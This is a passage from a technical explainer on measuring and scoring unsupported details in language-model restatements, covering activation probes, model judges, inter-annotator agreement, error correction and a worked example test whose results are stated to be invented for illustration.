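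The remaining 1.4% fitted none of the labels. So in 85% of the errors, the model had no clear preference for the correct answer before it saw the text. In the "wrong knowledge" errors, memory may have overridden the document, the model may have missed the relevant passage, or the retrieved text may not have corrected the mistake. Tong and colleagues call their labels behavioural signatures and do not claim that the labels identify the cause.

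"Context distraction" is the most informative label for a restating test, because it marks cases where the model favors the right answer without the text but repeatedly gets it wrong with the text. The researchers applied a variant of this method to DROP, a reading test with many questions that require arithmetic. They cut the passage down to one or two relevant sentences instead of removing it. Of 500 errors, 57% were persistent mistakes on questions that the model could answer from the shortened passage. These errors seem to come from handling the full passage, since the model could do the rest of the task. The figure isn't comparable with TriviaQA's 11.2%, because the two tests measure different abilities.

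### AttriWiki

All the methods so far use the model's writing to infer a detail's source. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Training a probe requires examples whose true source is known. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created them with AttriWiki, a program that builds prompts from Wikipedia so that the model has only one source available:

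1. **Choose a name.** GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, excluding numbers and dates.
2. **Test the model's memory.** Three differently worded prompts check whether the model can produce the name without the passage. One success is enough to class the name as known.
3. **Remove one source.** If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini removes it from the passage, so a correct answer has to come from memory. If the model doesn't know it, the name stays and some other name is removed, so the answer has to come from the passage.
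4. **Ask for the name.** The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called".

This design avoids the conflict that altered documents create. Brink and colleagues argue that earlier probes, trained on contradictory passages, did not separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a contradiction.

They built between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three small open models. Their main probe combines activations from all the model's layers:

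h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ and P(memory) = σ(w · h̄ + b).

hₗ is the list of activations in layer l, αₗ is the weight given to that layer, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training sets w, b and the α values. The researchers trained on 64% of the examples, used 16% to adjust the settings and tested on the other 20%. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and test sets.

The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes. Guessing would give about 0.5.

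| Model | Best text-only classifier | Probe at the answer's first token | Probe at the end of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.675 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

The text-only classifiers used the wording of the passages but no activations. Two kinds, one based on word counts and the other on embeddings, scored between 0.65 and 0.68, which is better than guessing, so wording alone partly predicts the class. Passages for the memory class contained more general terms, such as countries and nationalities, while the other class had more phrases like "born in". A probe could use the same clues, so about 0.67 is a fairer baseline than 0.5, though the probes still score far above it.

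The probe also worked on other data without retraining. It correctly labelled 92% to 99.6% of answers from SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, and 95% to 99.6% from WebQuestions, which supplies no passage. But these scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier could score perfectly on both sets just by detecting whether the prompt contains a passage.

Brink and colleagues tested for that shortcut by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The linear probe still labelled 92% of the answers as coming from memory. In a harder test, the irrelevant passage contained the words of the correct answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex classifier's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The linear probe had apparently learned more than whether the answer appeared in the prompt, but answer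 words in an irrelevant passage could still cause errors.

### What the activations prove

High scores show that the activations contain information about the source in prompts where only one source was available. They don't show that the model uses this information or could report it if asked.

They also don't settle the Harry Potter question. When Brink and colleagues asked the models questions they could answer from either memory or the passage, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. This suggests that the probe doesn't simply detect famous facts, since it would then have labelled most of these answers as memory. But nobody knows the true source of those answers, which may be a mixture of the two, so a tester can't check the labels.

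The closest available check uses passages that contradict the model's background knowledge. On a set of such passages, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe designed for conflicts. The AttriWiki probe therefore still works on prompts with two sources, but it makes considerably more mistakes than on its own test data.

Knowing whether a model read or remembered an answer doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Models made up to about 70% more errors when they apparently relied on an irrelevant passage instead of memory, and about 30% more when they relied on memory instead of a relevant passage. But many errors remained even when models used the right source; for example, a model can copy the wrong name from the correct passage.

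Each model needs its own probe, and because the method works on names, it would not label a vague claim such as "the condition has worsened steadily". Developers of closed models could train a probe, but outside testers could not, because they have no access to the activations.

### A second model as the reader

An outside tester can still use activations by running the finished answer through a different, open model, which O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) call an observer in *A Single Direction of Truth*. The observer processes the source text followed by the answer, and a linear probe on its activations at the final full stop estimates whether the last sentence is unsupported. The tester doesn't need to know which model wrote the answer.

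This probe checks whether a detail is supported but doesn't identify its source, so in the museum example it might flag both Bell and the tailor's widow without distinguishing between them.

The researchers tested the method on news summaries and on ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one. In one story, a bald character goes for a haircut. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries and 0.75 on ContraTales, where detecting the error requires some reasoning. This was a modest improvement over a simple measure of word overlap, which scored 0.66 on the stories. A larger observer, Gemma 2 27B, reached 0.84 on them.

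A probe trained on one news set worked almost as well on the other. But a GPT model had written the unsupported sentences in both sets after being told to add a made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues warn that such sentences may have recognizable patterns that natural errors lack, so the near-perfect news scores may overstate how well the probe would detect those errors.

They also tested whether the pattern the probe found affects what a model writes. They took a probe trained on Gemma 2 2B and added its direction (its list of weights) to the same model's activations as the model began a summary. Pushing the activations strongly one way produced unsupported claims in 86% of summaries. Pushing equally hard the other way produced them in 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive. This is causal evidence that the direction influences unsupported claims. A high F1 score can't provide such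 evidence.

When the researchers ran a probe on a million pieces of unrelated text, those it rated least like hallucinations consistently contained repeated phrases. The probe's direction may therefore represent copying as well as support from the source. A tester using the probe on restatements should include faithful paraphrases to see whether it wrongly flags them for using new words.

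## How are the answers scored, and how is the scoring checked?

To score a restatement, a tester splits it into claims, compares each one with the source, and counts the claims that the source doesn't support and those that the restatement leaves out. A simple program can do this for names and exact copies, but a person or another model has to score prose, and both make mistakes. When the software company Vectara compared standard detectors of unsupported claims in 2025, none reached an average accuracy of 78%. Testers therefore check their scorers against human labels, although a common measure of agreement can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same.

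### From an answer to a score

The museum answer can be scored in four steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** The part about the telephone has four: the museum has a wall telephone, it dates from 1907, its case is oak, and the inventory lists Bell as its inventor. Splitting the rest in the same way gives 12 claims.
2. **Match each claim to the source.** The date 1907 is in the first line of the inventory, but Bell is nowhere in it.
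3. **Label each claim.** Nine are supported, if the tester accepts "about 30 centimetres" for 12 inches. Bell, the steady decline and the tailor's widow are unsupported.
4. **Count what is missing.** This step starts from the source. The inventory contains 13 facts, and the answer gives nine of them. It leaves out the globe, the globe's material and the results of the barometer's two inspections.

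Let N be the number of claims in the answer and S the number that are supported. Let G be the number of facts the answer should contain and F the number it does contain. Then

precision = S / N = 9/12 = 75%,

rate of unsupported claims = (N − S) / N = 3/12 = 25%,

recall = F / G = 9/13 = 69%.

S and F are equal here, but they would differ if the answer stated a fact twice or added a valid inference.

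All three figures depend on how the tester splits the text into claims. If each object and its description count as one claim, three of the four claims contain an error, and the unsupported rate rises from 25% to 75%. If the tester checks only whether each object is in the inventory, precision is 100% and recall is 80%. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, warns that scores based on different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

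### Programs, detectors, judges and people

Exact matching, the simplest way to compare a claim with the source, uses a program that searches for the expected words and gives the same result every time. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses it on questions with two conflicting answers, sorting each output by whether it contains one answer, the other, both or neither. The researchers then had a model label 100 outputs per dataset without seeing the program's labels. On one dataset, the program's shares for the four classes were 57%, 9%, 34% and 0%, and the model's were 59%, 10%, 30% and 1%. The shares are close, but they don't show whether the two methods labeled each output the same way.

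Because exact matching misses faithful paraphrases, testers also use:

- **A trained detector**, usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate whether a source supports a text.
- **A model judge**, a general language model that receives the source, the answer and scoring instructions.
- **Human annotators**, whose labels usually serve as the standard for the other methods.

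Human labels can be unreliable too. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with paid online workers who had passed a qualification test. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. Annotators marked the words that were wrong and chose an error type for each mark. The workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60.

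The researchers then checked samples of the marks by hand. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the workers' marks fully correct. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because half of the models' sample came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The models' sample also had the same number of marks for each category within each task, so rare errors counted for more than they would in normal use.

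Models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong category. They also marked harmless rounding as misleading, and sometimes wrote that wind-speed data was missing when it was there. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's agreement with the researchers' marks from an F1 of 0.20 to 0.11.

Marking words works badly for omissions, since the missing globe leaves nothing in the answer to mark. The boundaries of a mark can also be unclear. For the barometer, one annotator might mark only "steadily" and another "has worsened steadily since 2015". Belikova and Rykov examined 376 cases in which one person's marks fell inside a wider area marked by others, and scored them in several ways:

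| Scoring rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| The boundaries must match exactly | 0.03 |
| Credit for shared characters | 0.61 |
| Full credit for any mark inside the wider area | 1.00 |

They propose the last rule as an addition to the others, and it shouldn't be used alone. In another of their tests, marks covering an average of 3% of the wrong text also scored 1.00.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

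Vectara sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents. Since 2023 it has published a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries of short articles contain unsupported claims. Its own trained detector, HHEM, scores the summaries. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested HHEM and rival detectors on four sets of human-labeled summaries.

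They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of unfaithful summaries that the scorer flags) and specificity (the share of faithful ones that it passes). Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for scoring whole summaries. FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, uses articles on which earlier detectors often disagreed.

| Scorer | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
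|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained detector) | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (trained detector) | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (model judge) | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o (model judge) | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini | – | 84.0% |

HHEM and GPT-4o helped select the FaithBench articles, which may have lowered their scores on that set. HHEM reached 66.7% on FaithBench when it checked summaries claim by claim.

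FaithJudge uses a language model as a judge and gives it labeled examples. Each FaithBench article has summaries by ten models, and people have marked the errors in all of them. To score one summary, the judge also receives the other nine with their marked errors. This considerably raised o3-mini's accuracy as a judge, but people must first label several answers about the same document, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than a stream of new documents.

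FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors (81.3%) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (86.7%), for an average of 84.0%. That average leaves out 151 less clear cases, including 84 summaries that annotators called "benign" because they added information that was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. FaithJudge passed 50 of these 84. In a restating test that forbids background knowledge, it might therefore miss additions such as Bell.

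Vectara has a commercial interest in these tools, but the paper reports HHEM's weaknesses. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the HHEM leaderboard ranked 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, and FaithJudge reversed six.

### Detector accuracy in 2026

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading detectors on answers based on supplied documents. The detectors still fell well short of the best possible performance, and a basic model judge was competitive with more elaborate methods. Errors in the human labels also made detection worse.

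*Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes a contest with 13 teams. In its detection task, the best systems reached an AUC-ROC of about 0.77, meaning they gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one about 77% of the time. The contest used factual questions in Arabic, so it is only indirect evidence about checking an answer against a document.

Neither result can be compared directly with Vectara's figures, because the texts, labels and measures all differ. Similar tests of judges built on the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

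### When the judge has the same fault

A model judge also has background knowledge, which it may use when it should be checking an answer against a document. Sun and colleagues found this while testing how models handle conflicts between background knowledge and supplied text. One passage said that people can treat most sudden toothaches at home, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the expected answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and the judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

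The researchers told the judge not to check facts or use world knowledge. On 50 answers, agreement between the judge and people was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa (explained below), and agreement between two people was 0.90.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges for this fault. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the true reference with a false one. They used either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer. Half of the candidates matched the reference and half didn't, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. These are the results on a set of science questions:

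| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

(The first column of figures comes from the random-swap questions.)

Most of the loss came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Llama scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference.

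To find the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answer as the reference. Scoring accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could score answers against a false reference when it matched their own answer. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

In the direct test, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. That is more encouraging than Sun and colleagues' suspicion that stronger models may make biased judging worse. They suspect this because GPT-5.2 was easily misled by passages it had been told to ignore, but that means it relied too much on the text, whereas the toothache judge relied on it too little.

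The bias matters most in tests with altered documents. If a judge relies on its own knowledge, it may reject a faithful answer and accept an answer in which the model replaced the document's fact with background knowledge. A tester can avoid this by having a program search the answers for the altered name. If the answers are too varied for that, the tester can first check how the judge scores a few answers against false references.

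### Checking the scorer by hand

In their study of padded lists, Barali and Paudel used a program to match each entry with the true items. To check the program, they each labelled the same 400 entries independently, without seeing the program's labels or which model had written the entries. They agreed on 370 and settled the other 30 together.

| Program's label | Share of these labels that were right | Share of such entries that it found |
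|---|---|---|
| True item, or part of one | 98% | 94% |
| Real text of the wrong kind | 85% | 96% |
| Invented | 69% | 66% |

They sampled about the same number of entries for each label. A random sample would have had only about 28 entries labeled "invented", since these made up 7% of the total, so the 69% figure would have been much less certain.

An average over all 400 entries would have hidden the matching program's weakness with invented entries. When the researchers corrected the program's count with their own labels, the invented share of the extra entries listed when a minimum was shown fell from 29.5% to 23.4%. Their main finding, that a minimum makes lists longer, doesn't depend on the program.

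Usman scored PhantomFill's forms with a program and its prose answers with a model judge. As a control, the judge also scored answers about posts that came with three real replies, all expressing the same view, and it correctly flagged no inventions. A second judge from another model family and a stronger model each agreed with the first judge on 93% of cases. None of these checks used human labels, so they might have missed an error that all the judges shared.

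### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers can agree often just because both give the same label most of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Suppose that the first scorer gives label c to a share a_c of the cases, and the second to a share b_c. If they labelled independently of each other, they would agree with probability

p_e = Σ a_c b_c, summed over all the labels.

Let p_o be the share of cases on which they actually agree. They beat chance by p_o − p_e, and the most they could beat it by is 1 − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

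κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Usman reports a kappa of 0.61 for the two judges that agreed on 93% of cases. Barali and Paudel agreed on 92.5% of entries, yet their kappa was 0.90. The kappas differ because the expected chance agreement, found by solving the formula for p_e, was about 82% for the two judges and 28% for Barali and Paudel, whose sample was spread evenly over the program's labels.

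The expected agreement would be 82% if each judge gave the more common verdict 90% of the time. In that case, when one judge gave the rarer verdict, the other would have agreed only about 65% of the time. Kappa reflects this weaker agreement on the rarer verdict, which is hard to see from the overall figure of 93%.

Kappa can also make good agreement look worthless. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, studied how much the lists given by AI search engines change when someone repeats a question. A model extracted the lists from the answers, and two annotators checked 180 of them. One marked all 180 correct and the other marked 178 correct, so they agreed on 178, or 98.9%. Chance agreement is then

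p_e = (180/180 × 178/180) + (0/180 × 2/180) = 98.9%,

which is exactly the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The annotators also checked the first item of each list, and both marked every one correct. Here p_e is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

These annotators agreed 98.9% of the time, but they disagreed about the only two lists that either of them marked as wrong. The sample had too few errors to show whether they could agree on one, so the kappa of 0 doesn't mean that they were guessing. A tester could find out whether they can agree on errors by adding some lists with deliberate mistakes.

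Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when most items get the same label. For the 180 lists it would be about 0.99. Reporting the full table of both annotators' labels is better than any single coefficient, because readers can then see how many errors the sample contained. None of these methods works directly when annotators mark words in a text. Kasner and colleagues point out that kappa needs a fixed set of items to label, while annotators may mark different numbers of passages in different places.

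### Correcting a rate for scorer error

If a tester knows how often a scorer is wrong, a formula can correct the rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of unsupported claims and p the share that the scorer flags. Let q₁ be its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The scorer flags some claims correctly and others by mistake, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is the unsupported claims that it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

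θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a separate sample. The 69% for "invented" labels can't be used as q₁, because it is the share of flagged entries that were invented, not the share of invented entries that the program flagged.

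The correction works badly with a weak judge. Its denominator, often written J, is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J quadruples the variance. The figures above give FaithJudge a J of 0.68.

That paper also warns against using one set of judge error rates to correct the scores of several models. A judge may recognize one model's errors more easily than another's, and a shared correction can then rank two models in the wrong order. FaithJudge may have this problem, because it flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than human annotators did. Testers comparing models should therefore label a sample of answers from each.

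### Checking the answer key and fixing the rules

A perfect scorer still gives wrong results if the answer key is wrong. In a blind check, people answer the questions without seeing the key, so it can't influence them. The final blind check by Barali and Paudel mostly confirmed their key. In an earlier round, the two researchers had used one-line definitions of what to count and matched the key on only 72.5% and 65.0% of documents. They used the disagreements to identify counting rules missing from the definitions, and added those rules before the final check.

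In the final check, the key was weakest for skills in job advertisements, where one researcher matched it on two of five documents and the other on three. The 400 hand-labelled entries also included five true items that the key had missed. Adding these to the key raised the minimum's effect on overlong lists only from 20.9 to 21.1 percentage points.

Preregistration means publishing the research questions, scoring rules and planned analyses before collecting the main results. Without it, researchers can try several reasonable rules and report the one that gives the most striking result, sometimes without realizing it. Barali and Paudel registered five main comparisons. One fixed rule counted many of the smallest model's answers as empty lists. Leaving that model out would have raised the average effect of a shown minimum from 0.62 to 0.80 extra entries. They kept 0.62 as the main result and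 reported 0.80 as a later analysis.

They also published a list of 12 departures from the plan. For example, they had intended to check the scoring program by hand before the full run but did so during the run.

Researchers can preregister a poor plan, or write one after seeing some of the data. Barali and Paudel ran a pilot on 60 of their 558 documents before preregistering. When they left those documents out, the effect was 0.66 extra entries, so the pilot documents did not create the result.

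## What does a complete test look like?

The test in this section uses questions about tables of familiar facts to find out how often a fictional model adds details and where those details come from. **All of the test's results are invented for illustration**, but the published studies beside them are real.

### Four versions of one table

The first table lists twelve moons. The tester prepares three versions of it and adds a fourth condition in which the model gets no table.

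| Moon | Planet | Year discovered | Altered version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phobos | Mars | 1877 | **1777** | Quilmar, Dorvex, 1871 |
| Deimos | Mars | 1877 | same | Besnath, Dorvex, 1871 |
| Io | Jupiter | 1610 | same | Ovrimel, Haltrune, 1623 |
| Europa | Jupiter | 1610 | same | Caldrise, Haltrune, 1623 |
| Ganymede | Jupiter | 1610 | same | Threnuk, Haltrune, 1623 |
| Callisto | Jupiter | 1610 | same | Yasmolt, Haltrune, 1623 |
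| Titan | Saturn | 1655 | same | Urvantil, Pelquor, 1661 |
| Rhea | Saturn | 1672 | same | Sneldar, Pelquor, 1680 |
| Enceladus | Saturn | 1789 | same | Mirqueth, Pelquor, 1783 |
| Titania | Uranus | 1787 | **1887** | Faldivar, Jostreme, 1779 |
| Miranda | Uranus | 1948 | same | Ekthorn, Jostreme, 1951 |
| Triton | Neptune | 1846 | **1989** | Garnovil, Wexalune, 1853 |

One request will ask for the moons dated before 1800. In the altered version, the correct list gains Phobos and loses Titania, so it still has eight moons. Triton's new date is the year Voyager 2 flew past Neptune, which will matter for the form.

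Changed values have to be consistent with each other. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) swapped valid values between rows of a football database and changed linked fields together, such as a country's name and its code. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions. It used rules to keep dates in order and totals correct, and web searches to check that the new names didn't already exist. The invented moons follow the same rules.

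Results from one table about moons might not hold for other subjects, so the tester writes 150 tables on different subjects, such as rivers, operas and chemical elements. Each has twelve rows and three altered values. This is a lot of work. Tighidet and colleagues spent about two hours per document, even with an AI system drafting the annotations, and people had to correct almost half of the drafted questions and answers.

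### Three requests

Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model can't see another version of the table. With any of the three tables, the prompt begins:

> Use only the table below, even if an entry looks wrong to you. If you doubt an entry, write your doubt on a separate line that starts with "Note:".

One of these requests follows, and then the table:

- **Repeat:** "Repeat the table exactly, with the same rows, columns and order. If a cell is empty, leave it empty."
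- **List:** "List every moon with a year before 1800 in the table. The list can have any length. If there are none, write 'None'."
- **Form:** "Fill in this form for Triton. Planet: … Year discovered: … Discoverer: … If the table does not give an entry, write 'Not in table'."

The table has no discoverers, so the correct entry in the last field is "Not in table".

The prompts without a table need a different opening. If they told the model to use only the table, a careful model would decline to answer, and the test wouldn't reveal its background knowledge. The tester therefore writes "Answer from what you know. If you don't know, write 'Don't know'", names the twelve moons, and asks for the same information.

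### The results

Each figure is the number of tables out of 150. A program scores the first two rows. For the form, a model judge decides whether the last field contains an unsupported claim, and a program then searches the flagged entries for the real answer.

| Invented results | True table | Altered table | Invented table | No table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat:** every cell correct | 147 | 141 | 144 | 21 |
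| **List:** exactly the right rows | 138 | 114 | 123 | 60 |
| **Form:** "Not in table" | 105 | 108 | 126 | – |
| **Form:** real answer, such as "William Lassell" | 36 | 24 | 0 | 120 |
| **Form:** guess that fits the table's values | 3 | 12 | 15 | – |
| **Form:** any other specific answer | 6 | 6 | 9 | – |

Lassell did discover Triton. With the true table, though, his name could have come from memory or from a guess about who was finding moons in 1846. The other versions help to separate the faults:

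- **Source confusion: compare the altered table with no table.** Lassell died in 1880, so the altered year of 1989 can't suggest his name. The model still gave the real answer for 24 altered tables. All 24 were among the 120 for which it also knew the answer without a table, so it added remembered facts in 20% of the cases where it could.
- **Over-extension: compare the altered table with the true one.** If the model writes "Voyager 2" when the year is 1989 but not when it is 1846, the guess started from the table's date. Guesses of this kind rose from 3 to 12.
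- **Invented details: look at the invented table.** If the model names "Edwin Harrow" as the discoverer of Garnovil, neither the table nor its training can have supplied the fact. It did something like this for 9 tables, or 6%.

The list can also be checked for source confusion. A model that restores the real years without saying so will include Titania and leave out Phobos. Suppose 24 of the 36 wrong lists from altered tables had exactly this error. If only Phobos were missing, the cause might be an ordinary omission, and the tester would need to compare how often the model omits Phobos with how often it omits moons whose dates hadn't changed.

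Wang and Liu's results suggest that a test should include questions harder than simple lookup. GPT-5.4-Mini, an OpenAI model, answered all 61 questions about a single row correctly with both the original and the altered tables. On questions that required connecting several tables, its accuracy fell from 95% with the originals to 85% with the altered ones. That drop is only 8 of 79 questions, but eight of the other nine models also did worse on these questions with the altered tables. When GPT-5.4-Mini also had to filter, order or compare rows, its accuracy fell from 77% to 58%. Wang and Liu plan to add a condition without tables and to check whether wrong answers match the original values. Until then, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from memory.

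### An ambiguous result

The model got 138 lists right with the true tables and 123 with the invented ones. It can't have been replacing invented facts with remembered ones, because it had learned no facts about the invented entries. Its knowledge of real moons may have helped with the true tables, for example by confirming an uncertain reading of a year, or strange names such as "Threnuk" may be harder to keep track of.

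A fifth version would separate these explanations. The tester keeps the invented years and planets but names the moons with ordinary words, such as "Lantern" and "Basket". These are easy to copy, and the model has learned no discovery dates for moons with those names. If the model gets about 138 lists right, the strange names were the problem, but if it stays near 123, the missing background knowledge is the more likely cause.

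Tighidet and colleagues found such a gap. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions when the documents were fictitious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also lost 7 percentage points on questions whose answers the document stated outright. When models failed on a fictitious document, they rarely gave the answer from the real one, so direct recall doesn't explain most of the loss. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that memory affects reasoning in a more complex way, but unfamiliar names could also have contributed.

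### Correcting a rate for scorer error

The judge flagged 45 of the 150 forms for true tables, or 30%. To check it, the tester labels 100 unsupported entries and 100 proper ones by hand. Suppose that the judge catches 90 of the first group and passes 95 of the second, so its sensitivity q₁ is 0.90 and its specificity q₀ is 0.95. The correction for scorer error gives

θ = (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 29.4%.

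The same correction lowers the rate for invented tables from 16% to 12.9%, so the gap between the two versions grows from 14 to 16.5 points.

The hand-labelled samples are small, which adds uncertainty. Leaving aside some small-sample adjustments, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

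where p is the flagged share, n is the number of forms, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of proper and unsupported entries that the tester labelled. For the true tables, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 39%. The term for proper entries is three times as large as the one for unsupported entries, so further labelling should concentrate on proper entries.

The tester needs hand labels from each version, because the judge might accept the correct name "William Lassell" but flag "Edwin Harrow". If the judge's sensitivity on true tables were only 0.75, the corrected rate for those tables would be 35.7%. In a real example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

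### Comparing each table with itself

Some subjects tempt a model to add facts more than others do. A paired comparison removes much of this variation by comparing two versions of the same table. Here are the judge's original verdicts on the forms:

| Invented results | Invented version: flagged | Invented version: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **True version: flagged** | 18 | 27 |
| **True version: not flagged** | 6 | 99 |

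Only the 33 tables with different verdicts affect the comparison. The difference is (27 − 6)/150, or 14 points. If b and c are the shares of tables flagged in only one version, here 0.18 and 0.04, the standard error is

√([b + c − (b − c)²] / n) = √(0.2004 / 150) = 3.7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 21 points. If the tester had used different subjects for the two versions, the same rates would have given an interval of about 5 to 23 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions.

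With four versions and three requests, a tester could make dozens of comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. It is safer to choose a few comparisons in advance and correct for how many there are. Barali and Paudel used Holm's method for their five main comparisons. If there were three, for example, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing would stop at the first p-value that missed its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies this correction and estimates how many questions a test needs.

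### How many tables?

The tester chose 150 tables by working backwards from the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller's formula, in simplified form, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is that difference and V is the variance of the paired differences. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. For yes-or-no results, V = d − δ², where d is the share of tables on which the two versions give different results. With d = 0.20, the test needs:

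| Smallest difference to detect | Tables needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 150 |
| 5 points | 621 |
| 3 points | 1,737 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tables needed. Until the tester runs a pilot, d is a guess, and a lower value reduces that number. In Miller's example, the scores vary less, and 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 points.

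### Twelve questions about one table

Asking for the discoverer of every moon would save work, but the 1,800 answers from twelve forms for each of 150 tables wouldn't be independent. A model that adds Lassell's name for Triton will probably add names for other moons too.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers about one table are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers about different tables, and 1 if they are always the same. Let each answer have variance v. The total of m answers about one table has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv, so its variance is

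mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the similarity increases the variance. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect for twelve answers is 6.5, and the 1,800 answers give about as much information as 277 independent ones. Asking twelve questions per table therefore gives less than twice as much information as asking one.

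Asking more questions about each table soon stops helping. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers to one prompt and shows that, however many there are, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, the answers about each table are worth at most two independent ones.

Real tests can lose even more:

- ***DiagnosticIQ* (2026)**, a test about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. With ρ near 0.90, the design effect is about 40 and the effective sample is only about 130. For a model that scored 75%, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 points. None of the four closest comparisons among the top models remained significant.
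- ***Who Gets Named* (2026)**, a study of when models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers with about 20 for each prompt. They were worth 407 independent ones.
- **DROP**, the reading test, has many questions about each passage. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error of a model's score three times as large.

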